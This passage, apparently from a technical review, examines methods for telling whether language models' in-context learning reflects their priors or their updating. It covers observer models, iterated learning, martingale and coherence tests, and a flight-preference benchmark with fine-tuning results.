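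The reply by Griffiths and colleagues is convincing about what Bayesian models are for. But the two sides are closer than their titles suggest on whether a fit or a misfit identifies the prior. Both want evidence beyond the fit, such as a measured prior or a new prediction that rival models don't make. *How robust are probabilistic models of higher-level cognition?* adds that the results also depend on which tasks researchers choose to report and which version of the model they apply to each.

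#### Modelling the observer instead

Rahnev and Denison (2018), in *Suboptimality in perceptual decision making*, reviewed eight classes of task in which people depart from the standard ideal observer. They concluded that researchers should stop asking whether behaviour is optimal and build detailed observer models instead. These models specify the likelihood, prior, costs and decision rule separately, and any of these may differ from what the experimenter assumed.

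People detecting a faint signal, for instance, often say "no" too readily or not readily enough. Some may treat a false "yes" as a kind of lie and a miss as an honest mistake, which is a difference in costs. When judging which way dots are moving, a person may answer "left" whenever distracted, which is a decision rule. Alternatively, leftward motion may produce noisier signals in that person's brain than rightward motion. In that case the likelihood differs, and the apparent bias is the best response to it.

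Rahnev and Denison also show why a small average gap can't rule out a bias. People who judge the tilt of a pattern usually look nearly unbiased as a group. Rahnev and Denison reanalysed 68 sessions from 17 people and found a significant preference for one of the two answers in 57 of the sessions. Each person's preference was fairly stable, but preferences can cancel out across people. A language model's errors could cancel out across prompts in the same way.

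*On the Origins of Suboptimality in Human Probabilistic Inference* compares each person's choices with those of 24 possible observers. Each observer uses one of three ways of choosing an answer from the posterior, and may or may not have sensory noise, a noisy estimate of the prior, or occasional lapses. *Point-estimating observer models for latent cause detection* includes observers that apply Bayes' rule correctly but have false beliefs about how the experimenter generated the display.

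Comparing models explains a gap better than attributing all of it to the prior, because it tests the alternatives against each other. It still can't separate observers that make identical predictions. For example, the two coin learners would fit the data equally well unless the experiment also changed something other than the number of tosses.

#### Counting the cost of thinking

Another response is to redefine "best" to account for how much computation a method takes. A *resource-rational* learner uses the best method it can run with the computation it has. Smell shows why exact inference can be impractical. People have about 1,000 kinds of smell receptor and can recognize thousands of odours, and exact inference over every possible pattern would take far too long. Griffiths and colleagues, who give this example, therefore suggest looking for approximations that give decent answers in reasonable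 time.

*From Bayes-optimal to heuristic decision-making in a two-alternative forced choice task* applies an information-theoretic version of the idea to human choices. In one simple form of such a theory, changing one's mind has a cost, and the learner chooses new beliefs to minimize

average surprise at the evidence + λ × KL(new beliefs ‖ old beliefs)

The surprise is the negative log-likelihood averaged over the new beliefs, and λ sets the weight of the penalty for changing beliefs. The best new beliefs are proportional to prior × likelihood^(1/λ), which is Bayes' rule when λ = 1 and the learner that gives each toss half weight when λ = 2.

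The same predictions about coins now have three explanations: a stronger prior, a failure to use the evidence fully, and the best possible use of the evidence by a learner that needs substantial resources to change its beliefs. The resource-rational explanation is useful if those resources can be measured independently, for example by limiting how long a model may reason and checking whether λ changes as predicted. Otherwise, λ is another parameter that can be adjusted to fit the data.

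### A limit on the loss under a rival prior

A defender of a language model can always argue that the model reasons well but starts from a different prior. Ozelim and Zenil found a way to test part of this defence without knowing that prior.

Suppose the rival predictor Q is a Bayesian mixture that includes the reference predictor P among its hypotheses, with prior weight c. The mixture's probability for any sequence is a sum over its hypotheses, and P alone contributes c × P(sequence). Therefore

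Q(sequence) ≥ c × P(sequence)

Taking −log₂ of both sides turns the probabilities into total losses:

total loss of Q ≤ total loss of P + log₂(1/c)

If the rival prior gives the reference a weight of one in 1,024, the rival's total loss can exceed the reference's by at most 10 bits, however long the sequence is. A model that lost half a bit more than the reference on every symbol would exceed that limit after 20 symbols. The bound holds for every individual sequence, so it applies even though Ozelim and Zenil selected their tasks unevenly.

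It matters that the model sees each symbol after predicting it. This happens in F-ICL's continuation tasks but not in its induction tasks, where the model gets the same new input again and again without seeing the answer. A version of the induction tasks that revealed each answer would need new data, because Ozelim and Zenil found matches among the stored answers for only two of the 3,422 prompts it would require.

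The 80 usable runs and 300 continuation tasks produced 23,998 complete paths, each containing one run's predictions for one output. On 29.6 percent of these paths, the model's total loss at some point exceeded the reference's by more than 10 bits. A rival prior could explain such a path only if it gave the reference a weight below one in 1,024.

#### The loss on the truth

A related bound holds regardless of the reference. Each output in F-ICL comes from a deterministic program. If a Bayesian mixture of such programs gives the true program a prior weight of w, it gives the true output a probability of at least w. Its total loss on the symbols that appear is therefore at most log₂(1/w).

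This loss exceeds 10 bits on 86.7 percent of the paths, but on only 26.1 percent if we count just the output bits and leave out the predictions about where the output ends. A loss above 10 bits shows that any prior that would justify the model's predictions gave the truth less than one chance in 1,024. It doesn't show that the model reasons badly, because the reference itself loses an average of about 17 bits per task, and random keystrokes exceed 10 bits on the half of the tasks whose outputs have six or more bits.

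The trend over time is more informative, because a mixture that includes the true program must eventually stop accumulating loss. Ozelim and Zenil compared the loss on the fifth to eighth symbols with the loss on the first four, counting the loss as zero after an output ended. A ratio near 1 means the loss continues at the same rate, and a ratio near 0 means it has almost stopped. The ratio was 0.75 overall and 0.42 on the output bits alone. They grouped the runs into 45 families, each containing the versions of one model at different numerical precisions. The ratio was closer to 1 than to 0 in 39 families overall, but in only 3 on the output bits alone.

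Most of the apparent failure to learn therefore comes from predicting when the output stops. On the bits themselves, the models' losses fell as a Bayesian learner's would, at least over this short stretch.

#### Why short sequences can't rule out every prior

All the outputs end by the ninth prediction, and for sequences this short some prior always reproduces a model's predictions exactly. This prior includes one program that prints each possible output, with a probability equal to the product of the model's predictions along that output. If a model gives a first symbol of 1 a probability of 0.7 and then gives another 1 a probability of 0.4, the programs whose outputs begin with 11 have a total prior probability of 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28. After the first 1, Bayes' rule divides 0.28 by 0.7, the total for outputs that begin with 1, which gives the model's prediction of 0.4.

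The resulting prior may be bizarre, but it is legitimate, and it gives the truth some positive weight w as long as the model never gave a correct symbol a probability of zero. Nine symbols can show that w must be small, but not that it must be zero. A longer sequence could require a smaller w. If the model kept losing a fixed amount on every symbol indefinitely, its total loss would eventually exceed log₂(1/w) for every positive w, so only a prior that gave the truth no weight could explain it.

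To reject a rival prior on this evidence, a researcher first has to set a minimum weight that a prior must give the true program. A minimum of one in a million would rule out a Bayesian explanation on the 39.3 percent of paths where the loss exceeds 20 bits. But F-ICL's own prior gives a program of 13 instructions a weight of only about one in 137 billion, so a minimum high enough to reject the models could also reject the reference on some tasks.

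## Experiments that separate priors from updating

A model may depart from an ideal observer because its prior differs, because it gives the evidence too much or too little weight, or because it infers correctly and then decides badly. To find out which, a researcher can hold most of the inference fixed and change one part. The designs below differ in which explanations they can exclude.

### Two features that predict equally well

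When two tasks fit every example in a prompt equally well, any preference the model shows for one must come from something other than the examples. Si, Friedman and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring Inductive Biases of In-Context Learning with Underspecified Demonstrations*, built prompts of 16 labelled texts in which two features always predicted the same label. In one case, every text labelled 1 was a positive film review and every text labelled 0 was a negative restaurant review. The models then labelled 1,200 texts for which the two features predicted different labels, such as positive restaurant reviews.

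Both models tested, davinci and text-davinci-002, mostly sorted reviews by sentiment rather than by length, punctuation or the presence of the word "food". They differed on tasks with pairs of texts, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another. Davinci tended to use surface features such as shared words, while text-davinci-002, which was trained on human feedback, used the meaning.

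Such a preference is most naturally explained by a prior, but it can also arise because the model can't use one of the features. For example, a model that can't work out whether one sentence follows from another will rely on shared words whatever its prior. The design therefore needs a control that shows the model can use both features. The 2026 test of "first" against "even" numbers has one, because the model usually chose the even number once the examples excluded "first", which shows that it could find and apply the rule it had not preferred.

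The design also shows the direction of a preference better than its strength. Si and colleagues took each model's most probable label, so a model that gave sentiment a 55 percent chance could look the same as one that gave it 99 percent.

A second experiment tested whether the models could be steered towards a chosen feature. The table gives text-davinci-002's average accuracy when the target was an alternative feature, such as length, instead of the dataset's usual one.

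| Change to the prompt | Labels that match the alternative feature |
|---|---|
| None | 30.5% |
| Some examples that fit only the alternative feature | 51.6% |
| An instruction that names the feature | 54.7% |
| Meaningful label words, such as "short" and "long" | 54.9% |
| An explanation after each example | 64.3% |

Clarifying examples raised the score to only about half. The cause could be a strong prior or weak updating, which we can distinguish using probabilities but not labels alone. If we state in the prompt that users mislabel one text in ten, each clarifying example should multiply the odds of the intended task by nine, however low they start. A model with a strong prior would start with low odds but increase them ninefold with each example, while a model that underweights evidence would increase them by less.

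### Fitting an observer and removing its parts

A researcher can also define an observer with adjustable parts, fit it to a model's answers, and see which parts are needed to fit them. Bazigaran and Sohn (2025) did this for the number game in *Concept Generalization in Humans and Large Language Models*. They took 255 sets of example numbers, and people's answers to them, from a public dataset (Bigelow and Piantadosi, 2016). They asked OpenAI's o1-mini whether each number from 1 to 100 belonged with the examples, and averaged the yes/no answers over ten runs.

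They first fitted λ, the share of prior probability on rules rather than intervals. The best value was 0.9 for people and 1 for o1-mini, which suggests that the model used only rules. They then changed the observer's other parts one at a time. The table gives the average Jensen-Shannon divergence from the answers, so lower is better.

| Observer | People | o1-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Full model, λ = 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.56 |
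| Full model, fitted | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| No size principle | 0.33 | 0.65 |
| Only the most probable hypothesis | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| Only the hypothesis with the highest likelihood | 0.66 | 0.42 |

The last observer ignores the prior and fits o1-mini best. Bazigaran and Sohn conclude that the model relies on maximum-likelihood inference. Most of that observer's advantage comes from sets with a single example, where o1-mini seldom accepted any number except the one it had seen. The list of intervals includes some that contain only one number, so after the example 43, the hypothesis with the highest likelihood is the interval containing only 43.

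But a different prior could produce the same behaviour. Suppose a full Bayesian observer puts 90 percent of its prior on concepts with one number and divides the rest equally among Tenenbaum's 33 rules. After the example 43, it gives "only 43" a probability of 95 percent, and a second example eliminates that hypothesis. The fitted full model could not express this prior, because λ controls all the intervals together. The value λ = 1 excludes the one-number intervals that make the maximum-likelihood observer fit well. The two results therefore don't combine into one account of o1-mini.

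Part of the contrast between o1-mini and people may also come from comparing an individual with a group. If o1-mini gave its best guess every time, averaging ten runs would not reveal its uncertainty. The human figures average at least nine people, who may have had different rules in mind, so they can look graded even if each person considered only one rule.

The best of the five observers still has a divergence of 0.42, and the fitted full model describes people much better than any of the five describes o1-mini. The comparison is therefore evidence against the losing observers as specified, but only weak evidence that the winner is right. The λ of 1 also comes from one model under one prompt. O1-mini is a small reasoning model from 2024, several generations behind current ones, and the other models in the study, including DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 8B, showed less systematic patterns.

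*Reasoning aligns language models to human cognition* (2026) fits a richer observer model, with separate parameters for memory, strategy, choice bias and awareness of hidden information. It finds that reasoning makes models' inferences more like people's, but that models still differ from people in how they choose what to sample. The separate memory parameter lets researchers distinguish forgotten evidence from an unusual prior, but only if the experiment varies how much there is to remember.

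### Functions drawn from a known prior

The hypothesis space for numbers and labels is hard to define because nobody knows which rules a model considers. Continuous functions allow a more systematic definition. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions, and its *kernel* specifies how similar the outputs are at nearby inputs. A *squared exponential* kernel produces very smooth functions, while a *Matérn ½* kernel produces jagged ones. Given the kernel, a formula gives the ideal prediction for any set of examples.

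Akata, Voudouris and colleagues (2026), in *In-Context Function Learning in Large Language Models*, drew 200 functions from each of four Gaussian processes and gave Alibaba's Qwen3 models up to 49 examples of inputs and noisy outputs. With more examples, the models' errors fell towards those of a Gaussian process with the right kernel. Their errors were well below those expected from copying the nearest example's output, so the models did more than look up a similar case. On quickly varying functions, the models had smaller errors than the Gaussian process after a few examples, which suggests that the reference was not quite ideal.

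These learning curves don't identify the models' own prior. To estimate it, Akata and colleagues calculated how probable each model's predictions would be under several kernels. For functions of one input, the predictions of models of every size were most probable under the Matérn ½ kernel, which produces jagged functions. This would mean that the models expect rough functions, whereas people tend to expect smooth ones.

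A control experiment undermined this result. Akata and colleagues applied the same test to predictions from Gaussian processes with known kernels, and the test didn't reliably identify those kernels. Predictions from a squared exponential process looked much more probable under the rougher Matérn ½ kernel than under their own. The researchers attribute the failure to Matérn ½'s wider predictions, which make almost any answer look acceptable.

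For example, suppose the smooth kernel predicts 1.00 with a standard deviation of 0.05, the rough one predicts 1.45 with a standard deviation of 0.30, and the model answers 1.15. The answer is closer to the smooth kernel's prediction, but it is three standard deviations from that prediction and only one from the rough kernel's. This makes it about nine times as probable under the rough kernel. If we allow for noise in the model's answers with a standard deviation of 0.20, the answer becomes about twice as probable under the smooth kernel.

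When Akata and colleagues made a correction of this kind, estimating the extra noise from the data, smoother kernels fit best in some cases, so the evidence for a general preference for roughness is weak. The models' predictions still favoured functions that vary over short distances.

The reverse finding for functions of several inputs needs the same caution. With four inputs, the squared exponential kernel scored best, and Akata and colleagues infer that models expect smoother functions in higher dimensions. The 8-billion-parameter model's average log-likelihood per prediction was about −0.75 under that kernel and −0.88 under Matérn ½. A Gaussian process that has learned nothing from the examples, with the variance they used, gives a log-likelihood of −0.92 to a value at the centre of its prediction. Both kernels' scores were close to that, so the comparison may mostly reflect the width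 of their predictions.

Training offers better evidence that the models can change. After fine-tuning on smooth functions, the 8-billion-parameter model made smaller errors on new functions of the same kind. Reinforcement learning also made its predictions more probable on jagged functions, while supervised training tended to make them less probable. But for Llama 3.1 8B, both methods made the predictions more probable under every kernel, which Akata and colleagues attribute to less noisy answers. Part of an apparent change in the prior could therefore come from reduced noise.

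### Feeding a model's answers back to it

Researchers can also use *iterated learning* to recover a prior without a list of kernels or fitted parameters. A learner sees some data and states a hypothesis. The researcher generates new data from that hypothesis, shows them to the learner in a fresh session, and repeats the process many times. If the learner samples each hypothesis from its posterior, the hypotheses eventually occur with the probabilities its prior assigns them.

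In the museum tasks, suppose a learner thinks that 60 percent of users sort by subject and that users mislabel one sentence in ten. In each round it sees one labeled sentence that the two tasks label differently. The learner's posterior for the subject task is 93 percent if the label fits that task and 14 percent if it fits the place task. A chain at "subject" moves to "place" with probability 0.9 × 0.07 + 0.1 × 0.86, or about 0.15. A chain at "place" moves to "subject" with probability 0.1 × 0.93 + 0.9 × 0.14, or about 0.22. Moves in the two directions balance when the chain spends 0.22 / (0.22 + 0.15) of its time at "subject", which is 60 percent, the learner's prior.

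In *Eliciting the Priors of Large Language Models using Iterated In-Context Learning* (2024), Zhu and Griffiths applied the method to GPT-4. They started with problems for which psychologists had already used it to recover people's priors, such as estimating proportions and predicting everyday quantities, and found that GPT-4's priors were broadly similar to people's. They then applied it to questions without human data, such as when superhuman AI would arrive.

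The method depends on the learner drawing from its posterior rather than giving its best guess.

| Learner with a 60 percent prior for "subject" | Share of the chain at "subject" |
|---|---|
| Draws from its posterior | 60% |
| Draws, but gives each example half weight | 62% |
| Always names the more probable task | 50% |

If a learner always names the more probable task, its answers don't reveal its prior, because a single label outweighs that prior every time. With a 95 percent prior on "subject", the same learner would always answer "subject". Many current models may behave like this, since Jang and colleagues found that instruction-tuned models sample poorly. A researcher can avoid the problem by asking the model for its probabilities and making the random draw outside the model, but then has to trust the probabilities it reports.

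If the model really samples, the method can distinguish learners that make identical predictions. The two coin learners from the previous section have posteriors with the same average but different widths. With four tosses per round, their chains would settle at standard deviations of 0.27 for the flat-prior learner and 0.22 for the other.

### Coherence without an outside prior

The designs so far try to discover the prior. Another approach looks for behaviour that no suitable prior could explain. If the examples are independent draws from one source, their order carries no information, so an ideal observer reaches the same conclusion in any order. The statistician Bruno de Finetti proved the converse, that if a predictor assigns the same probability to every ordering of a sequence, for sequences of any length, its predictions are those of a Bayesian observer with some prior.

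#### Changing the order

The simplest test changes the position of one piece of evidence. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) placed the same finding first, fourth, seventh or tenth among ten items and kept the neutral filler in the same order. In four of the models, including Qwen3 with and without written reasoning, the finding changed the stated belief more when it came first. *Elicitation Matters* (2026) reports a similar order effect when models predict an unknown function, a task in which a Gaussian process reaches the same final state whatever order the evidence comes in.

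Training can remove order effects. *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs* trained models to imitate a Bayesian assistant and found that they were insensitive to the order of the first four rounds of evidence. This test can't detect whether the models' priors were wrong.

#### Letting the model imagine the missing data

*Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* (Falck, Wang and Holmes, 2024) illustrates the martingale property with a drug trial of 100 patients, 50 of whom have results. A company could ask a model to predict the next patient's outcome directly, or have it first invent results for other patients without results, then make the prediction, and average over many such runs. The two predictions should agree because the invented results contain no new information. If they differ, the model has in effect updated on data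 it made up.

Three artificial experiments tested models including Llama 2 and GPT-4. The property held over short invented sequences, but predictions drifted over longer ones. The models' uncertainty also didn't shrink with more data the way a Bayesian observer's would. These failures rule out every prior under which the examples are independent draws from one source, but not a prior under which order matters.

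Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) applied the idea to ordinary multiple-choice questions in *From Drift to Coherence*. They asked Llama 3.1 8B the same question repeatedly in one conversation and recorded its token probabilities. The average probabilities changed over roughly the first five answers and then settled. When the prompt began with five answers drawn from separate conversations, most of this early change disappeared.

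Stable averages are a weak sign of good inference. A model that picked A with probability 0.7 and then repeated its first answer forever would pass the martingale test. Its probability for A would go to 1 in 70 percent of runs and to 0 in the rest, so the average would stay at 0.7. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that stable averages are necessary for the martingale property but don't establish it. Their setting also provides no outside evidence, so it tests whether the model treats its own answers as new information rather than how it learns from a user.

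More generally, a learner that underweights evidence can still pass. The coin learner that gives each toss half weight passes too, because it predicts exactly like a fully Bayesian learner with a stronger prior. In the museum case, the half-weight learner narrowly fails. Its 60 percent belief in the subject task would rise to 61.5 percent on average after one separating sentence, a drift that would take many trials to detect.

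#### How far beliefs move

The size of the changes in belief gives a further check. For a Bayesian observer, the average squared change in a belief p equals the average fall in its uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). In the museum case with full weight, both averages are 0.15 for one separating sentence. More movement than that suggests overreaction, and less suggests that the observer stays too close to its prior.

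*LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) uses this check to explain why background knowledge helped models only a little when they chose experiments. The models might have been too attached to that knowledge or too quick to abandon it. The study rules out the first explanation because the models' beliefs changed most after the first results. It also regresses each change in belief on the belief before it. The slope should be zero for a Bayesian observer, since the current belief shouldn't predict the next change.

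#### The model's own prior and likelihood

A stricter test asks the model for its prior, its likelihoods and its posterior, and checks whether the first two imply the third. On a log scale, the calculation is an addition:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + log likelihood ratio

*Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (2025) measures this consistency with a score called the Bayesian Coherence Coefficient and finds that, among models without instruction tuning, larger ones are more coherent. *Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (2026) applies the score to games, both to the beliefs that models state and to beliefs read from their internal activity. In that version, the score is the correlation between the change in log odds and the log likelihood ratio. A correlation ignores scale, so a learner that gives every piece of evidence half weight would get a perfect 1, although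 the slope of the relationship would show the error.

*Latent Coherence* (2026) tests whether models follow a related rule, the law of total probability. If a model thinks that 60 percent of users sort by subject, and that these users have a 90 percent chance of giving label X while everyone else has a 10 percent chance, it must assign X a probability of 58 percent. The study rewords each question several times to separate unstable answers from persistent contradictions. Two of the models it tested were coherent to within about 2 percentage points on average.

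Coherence and accuracy can conflict. In *LLMs are not (consistently) Bayesian*, Chen, Jörke and colleagues (2026) compared several ways for a model to incorporate evidence. Some produced nearly Bayesian updates, but those that followed a learned heuristic often did better on the final task. Chen and colleagues infer that the models' probabilities describe the world inaccurately, so exact updating carries the error into the answer.

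The museum tasks show how this can happen. Suppose users mislabel three sentences in ten, but the model updates as if they mislabel one in ten. It starts with equal priors and is given one sentence that the tasks label differently.

| Update | Probability of the task that fits the label | Average log loss in bits |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% | 1.00 |
| Exact, from the model's own likelihood | 90% | 1.10 |
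| Half weight | 75% | 0.89 |
| Exact, from the true likelihood | 70% | 0.88 |

When the model applies Bayes' rule correctly to its own likelihood, it does worse than a model that ignores the evidence. Violating the rule brings it close to the ideal observer, so correcting only its updating would make its answers worse.

### Supplying one missing piece

A researcher who suspects one part of the inference is wrong can put the correct version of that part in the prompt. If this closes the gap between the model and the ideal observer, the model's own version was at least part of the cause.

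#### The prior

*Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment* (2026) uses this design with medical records. For each of 4,580 snapshots of patients who might need mechanical ventilation, it gave a model the same record five times, each with a different prior risk, for a total of 22,900 responses. Since nothing else in the prompt changes, any difference between the responses to one snapshot comes from the prior risk.

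It is harder to say how large the difference should be. The study measures the average change in predicted risk for each 10-point increase in the prior. But suppose the record multiplies the odds of ventilation by four. A Bayesian observer would then turn a prior of 10 percent into 31 percent, 50 into 80, and 90 into 97. The prediction rises by about 12 points per 10-point increase in the prior between 10 and 50 percent, but by only about 4 between 50 and 90, although the observer applies the same rule throughout. In log odds, the slope is exactly 1 across both ranges, so log odds are the better scale for judging a model.

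Even a slope of 1 is right only if the supplied prior and the record are separate sources of information. If the record already contains all the evidence behind the prior, using both counts that evidence twice.

A model may also fail to rely on a fact supplied in its prompt. *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian* found that observed tosses outweighed explicit instructions about a coin's bias. An observer who fully trusted such an instruction would learn nothing about the bias from the tosses, so the models must have treated it as fallible or neglected it. The study attributes most departures from Bayes' rule to poor priors rather than poor updating. A model's prediction before the first toss reveals the prior's average but not its strength, and a stronger prior can produce the same later predictions as less weight on each toss.

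Stating the prior and the likelihood in the prompt avoids most of these problems. ProteinWorld does this, and reasoning models' near-perfect results there show that they can update when given both.

#### The posterior

Giving the model the posterior removes the need for inference and tests what the model does with it. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing LLM Negotiation Agents Beyond Deal Rate*, do this in TERMS-Bench, a benchmark in which a model negotiates a price with a simulated buyer or seller. This counterpart has a hidden price limit, a level of urgency, and a stance that is conciliatory, neutral or aggressive. Because the researchers wrote the simulation, they can calculate the exact posterior over these traits after each round.

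They run the same negotiations in three versions. The model infers the traits itself, receives the exact posterior, or learns the true traits. They then divide the distance between the model's ordinary profit and that of a calculated reference strategy into three parts:

total gap = (profit with posterior − ordinary profit) + (profit with true traits − profit with posterior) + (reference profit − profit with true traits)

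The paper calls these parts inference, uncertainty and control. The table gives each as a share of the total gap.

| Model | Inference | Uncertainty | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1% | 130% | −31% |
| Grok 4.20 | 18% | 82% | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 18% | 53% | 29% |
| GPT-4o-mini | −6% | 8% | 98% |

The exact posterior hardly helped Claude Opus 4.7 and slightly hurt GPT-4o-mini, an older and weaker model. Yet the models' own estimates had room for improvement. Over ten rounds, the error in the stronger models' stated beliefs stayed flat or grew, even as evidence accumulated. Grok 4.20 had the most accurate beliefs of the 13 models but earned only middling profits, so more accurate beliefs evidently don't improve bargaining by themselves. Samanta and colleagues likewise found that better inference didn't reliably lead to better predictions.

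A small inference share could arise either because the model accepted the supplied posterior but still bargained badly, or because it ignored the posterior and relied on its own impression. Asking the model to restate its beliefs after it receives the posterior would help to distinguish these causes.

The uncertainty share can include losses from poor decisions as well as from missing information. Even a perfect negotiator bargains better after learning the other side's limit. Suppose a model earns 60 points with the posterior and 80 with the true traits, while the best possible strategy earns 75 with the posterior alone. The method attributes the whole 20-point difference to uncertainty, but 15 of those points come from poor decisions under uncertainty, and no negotiator with only the posterior could gain the other 5. Separating the two losses would require knowing the profit of the best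 strategy that has only the posterior.

Claude Opus 4.7's negative control share means that it beat the reference strategy once it knew the true traits. Zhang and colleagues note that the reference strategy is a discretized calculation, so it can miss the best price. They also describe it as optimal for the prior over traits. If the reference strategy has to infer the traits, a model that has been told them has an unfair advantage.

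### What each design can exclude

| Design | What it can exclude | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Two equally predictive features | That the examples favoured the model's choice | A prior, or inability to use the other feature |
| The same, with clarifying examples | Inability to use the other feature, if the model switches | If it doesn't switch, a strong prior or weak updating |
| Fitted observer with parts removed | The variants that fit worse, as specified | Untested variants, and any that predict the same answers |
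| Functions from known Gaussian processes | Kernels that fit badly, if the test recovers known kernels | Noise in the answers that looks like a preference |
| Answers fed back repeatedly | Priors that differ from the chain, if the model samples from its posterior | A model that gives its best guess instead |
| Order and martingale tests | On failure, every prior that treats examples as independent draws from one source | On a pass, a wrong prior or evenly underweighted evidence |
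| The model's own prior and likelihood against its posterior | On failure, a mistaken prior as the sole cause | Whether the prior and likelihood are true |
| Correct prior in the prompt | Ignorance of the prior | A wrong likelihood, poor updating, or neglect of the supplied prior |
| Exact posterior in the prompt | Inability to calculate the posterior | Poor decisions, or neglect of the supplied posterior |
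| True answer in the prompt | Uncertainty about the answer | Failure to act on it |

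## Inferring a user's preferences from choices

In most of the tests so far, a model had to find a rule that labels sentences, numbers or strings. An assistant that books travel has to work out what its user wants, often only from the user's past choices. Choices are ambiguous in the same way as labelled examples, since a traveller who takes a cheap, short flight may care about price, duration or both. The flight task of Qiu and colleagues is small enough for a computer to calculate the Bayesian inference exactly.

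### The flight task

A conversation has five rounds. In each round, the assistant sees three flights, recommends one, and then learns which one the simulated user prefers. Every flight has a departure time, a duration, a number of stops and a price, each on a scale from 0 (earliest, shortest, fewest or cheapest) to 1. The user has a hidden weight for each feature, which can be −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 or 1. A negative weight means the user prefers low values, and 0 means the user doesn't care about that feature. The user multiplies each value by its weight, adds up the results and picks the flight with the highest total.

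Each of the four features has five possible weights, which gives 5⁴ = 625 possible users. Excluding the user with no preference about any feature leaves 624. The Bayesian Assistant starts by giving each of these candidates equal probability. A candidate's likelihood is 1 if that user would have picked the chosen flight and 0 otherwise, so each choice eliminates some candidates and leaves the rest equally probable. The assistant then averages the remaining candidates' weights and recommends the flight that scores highest with those averages.

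Suppose that flights have only a price and a duration, and that only three users are possible. The numbers after each flight are its price and duration.

| Candidate user | Weights | Flight A (0.2, 0.9) | Flight B (0.4, 0.3) | Flight C (0.9, 0.4) | Prior | Posterior if the user picks B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about price | −1, 0 | −0.20 | −0.40 | −0.90 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Cares about both, but more about price | −1, −0.5 | −0.65 | −0.55 | −1.10 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
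| Cares only about duration | 0, −1 | −0.90 | −0.30 | −0.40 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

The user picks B. Someone who cared only about price would have picked A, which rules out that candidate. The two remaining candidates have average weights of −0.5 for price and −0.75 for duration. The next round offers three new flights.

| Weights used | Flight D (0.1, 0.6) | Flight E (0.6, 0.2) | Flight F (0.3, 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
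| Both, but more about price | −0.40 | −0.70 | −0.45 |
| Only duration | −0.60 | −0.20 | −0.30 |
| Average | −0.50 | −0.45 | −0.375 |

The assistant recommends F, which suits either user fairly well but which neither would choose. F is the best recommendation if the aim is to maximize the user's average satisfaction. But Qiu and colleagues measure how often the recommendation matches the user's choice, and F never would, while D or E would match half the time. Such cases may be uncommon with hundreds of candidates. Still, some other rule could match users' choices more often than the Bayesian Assistant does, so a model's shortfall against the Bayesian Assistant is only a minimum estimate of its shortfall against the best possible rule.

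### How models and people did

After each round, the researchers tested the models on 100 new sets of three flights without telling them the right answers. The table gives the percentage of correct recommendations. Guessing would get about 33% right.

| Assistant | After one round | After five rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37 | 37 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 37 | 40 |
| Llama 3 8B | 36 | 38 |
| Llama 3 70B | 45 | 58 |
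| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37 | 37 |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 42 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 40 | 42 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 45 | 51 |
| People | 39 | 47 |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58 | 81 |

The figures for people come from 720 participants, who together advised 48 of the simulated users. The participants improved more than most of the models but tended to fall back on simple rules. Given one set of flights, 60 percent of participants recommended the cheapest to a user who didn't care about price. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) reports that models often do the same.

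These models date from 2024 and 2025. Filbry and colleagues found near-exact inference in newer reasoning models, which suggests that current models could do much better, at least if the prompt listed the possible users and how they choose. The flight prompt specifies only that the user has fixed preferences.

Qiu and colleagues tried to improve Gemma 2 9B's accuracy by prompting it to reason step by step, giving it the flights' features as plain numbers, and extending the conversation to 30 rounds. None of this raised accuracy above 39 percent, partly because Gemma made poor use of what it had inferred. When the researchers had it rate the user's preferences and calculated the recommendation from those ratings, accuracy rose from 37 to 48 percent.

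In another test, the prompt included the Bayesian Assistant's posterior. The accuracy of Gemma's own recommendations barely changed, at 38 percent, while the accuracy of recommendations calculated from its ratings rose to 62 percent. The Bayesian Assistant needs only the average weight of each feature, so ratings that accurately repeated the supplied probabilities would have given about 81 percent. By this measure, Gemma neither repeated the probabilities accurately nor acted on them.

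### Learning from guesses or from answers

The researchers then fine-tuned three of the small models in two ways. Each model trained on 6,240 conversations, ten for every simulated user, in which the user revealed the preferred flight after each recommendation. Only the recommendations the models learned to imitate differed. In *oracle teaching*, they were always the user's true choices, while in *Bayesian teaching* they were the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, about 40 percent of which were wrong.

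| Accuracy after one and five rounds | Untrained | Trained on true choices | Trained on guesses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 37%, 37% | 50%, 61% | 57%, 76% |
| Llama 3 8B | 36%, 38% | 48%, 62% | 57%, 75% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 37%, 37% | 43%, 53% | 55%, 68% |

When training data is limited, wrong recommendations can teach a model more than right ones, because the true choices are a noisy training signal. With unlimited data this advantage would probably disappear, since a model that learns to predict true outcomes as well as possible ends up close to the posterior predictive, as the transformers trained on coin tosses showed.

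Suppose the conversation so far makes one flight 60 percent likely to be the user's choice and another 40 percent. A teacher that follows these probabilities always recommends the likelier flight. The user's true choice is the other flight in four out of ten such conversations, for reasons the conversation doesn't reveal. A learner that saw the true choices from five such conversations and went with the majority would have a 32 percent chance of learning to recommend the less likely flight. After 25 conversations, the chance would still be 15 percent. A single recommendation from the teacher shows which flight is likelier, which would otherwise take many true choices to establish.

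Two control experiments with Gemma fit this explanation. One tested whether errors help just by keeping a model from memorizing its training data. The researchers replaced 40 percent of the true choices with random wrong flights, and accuracy after five rounds fell from 61 to 45 percent. The Bayesian Assistant's errors differ from these random ones because they follow from the evidence available at the time.

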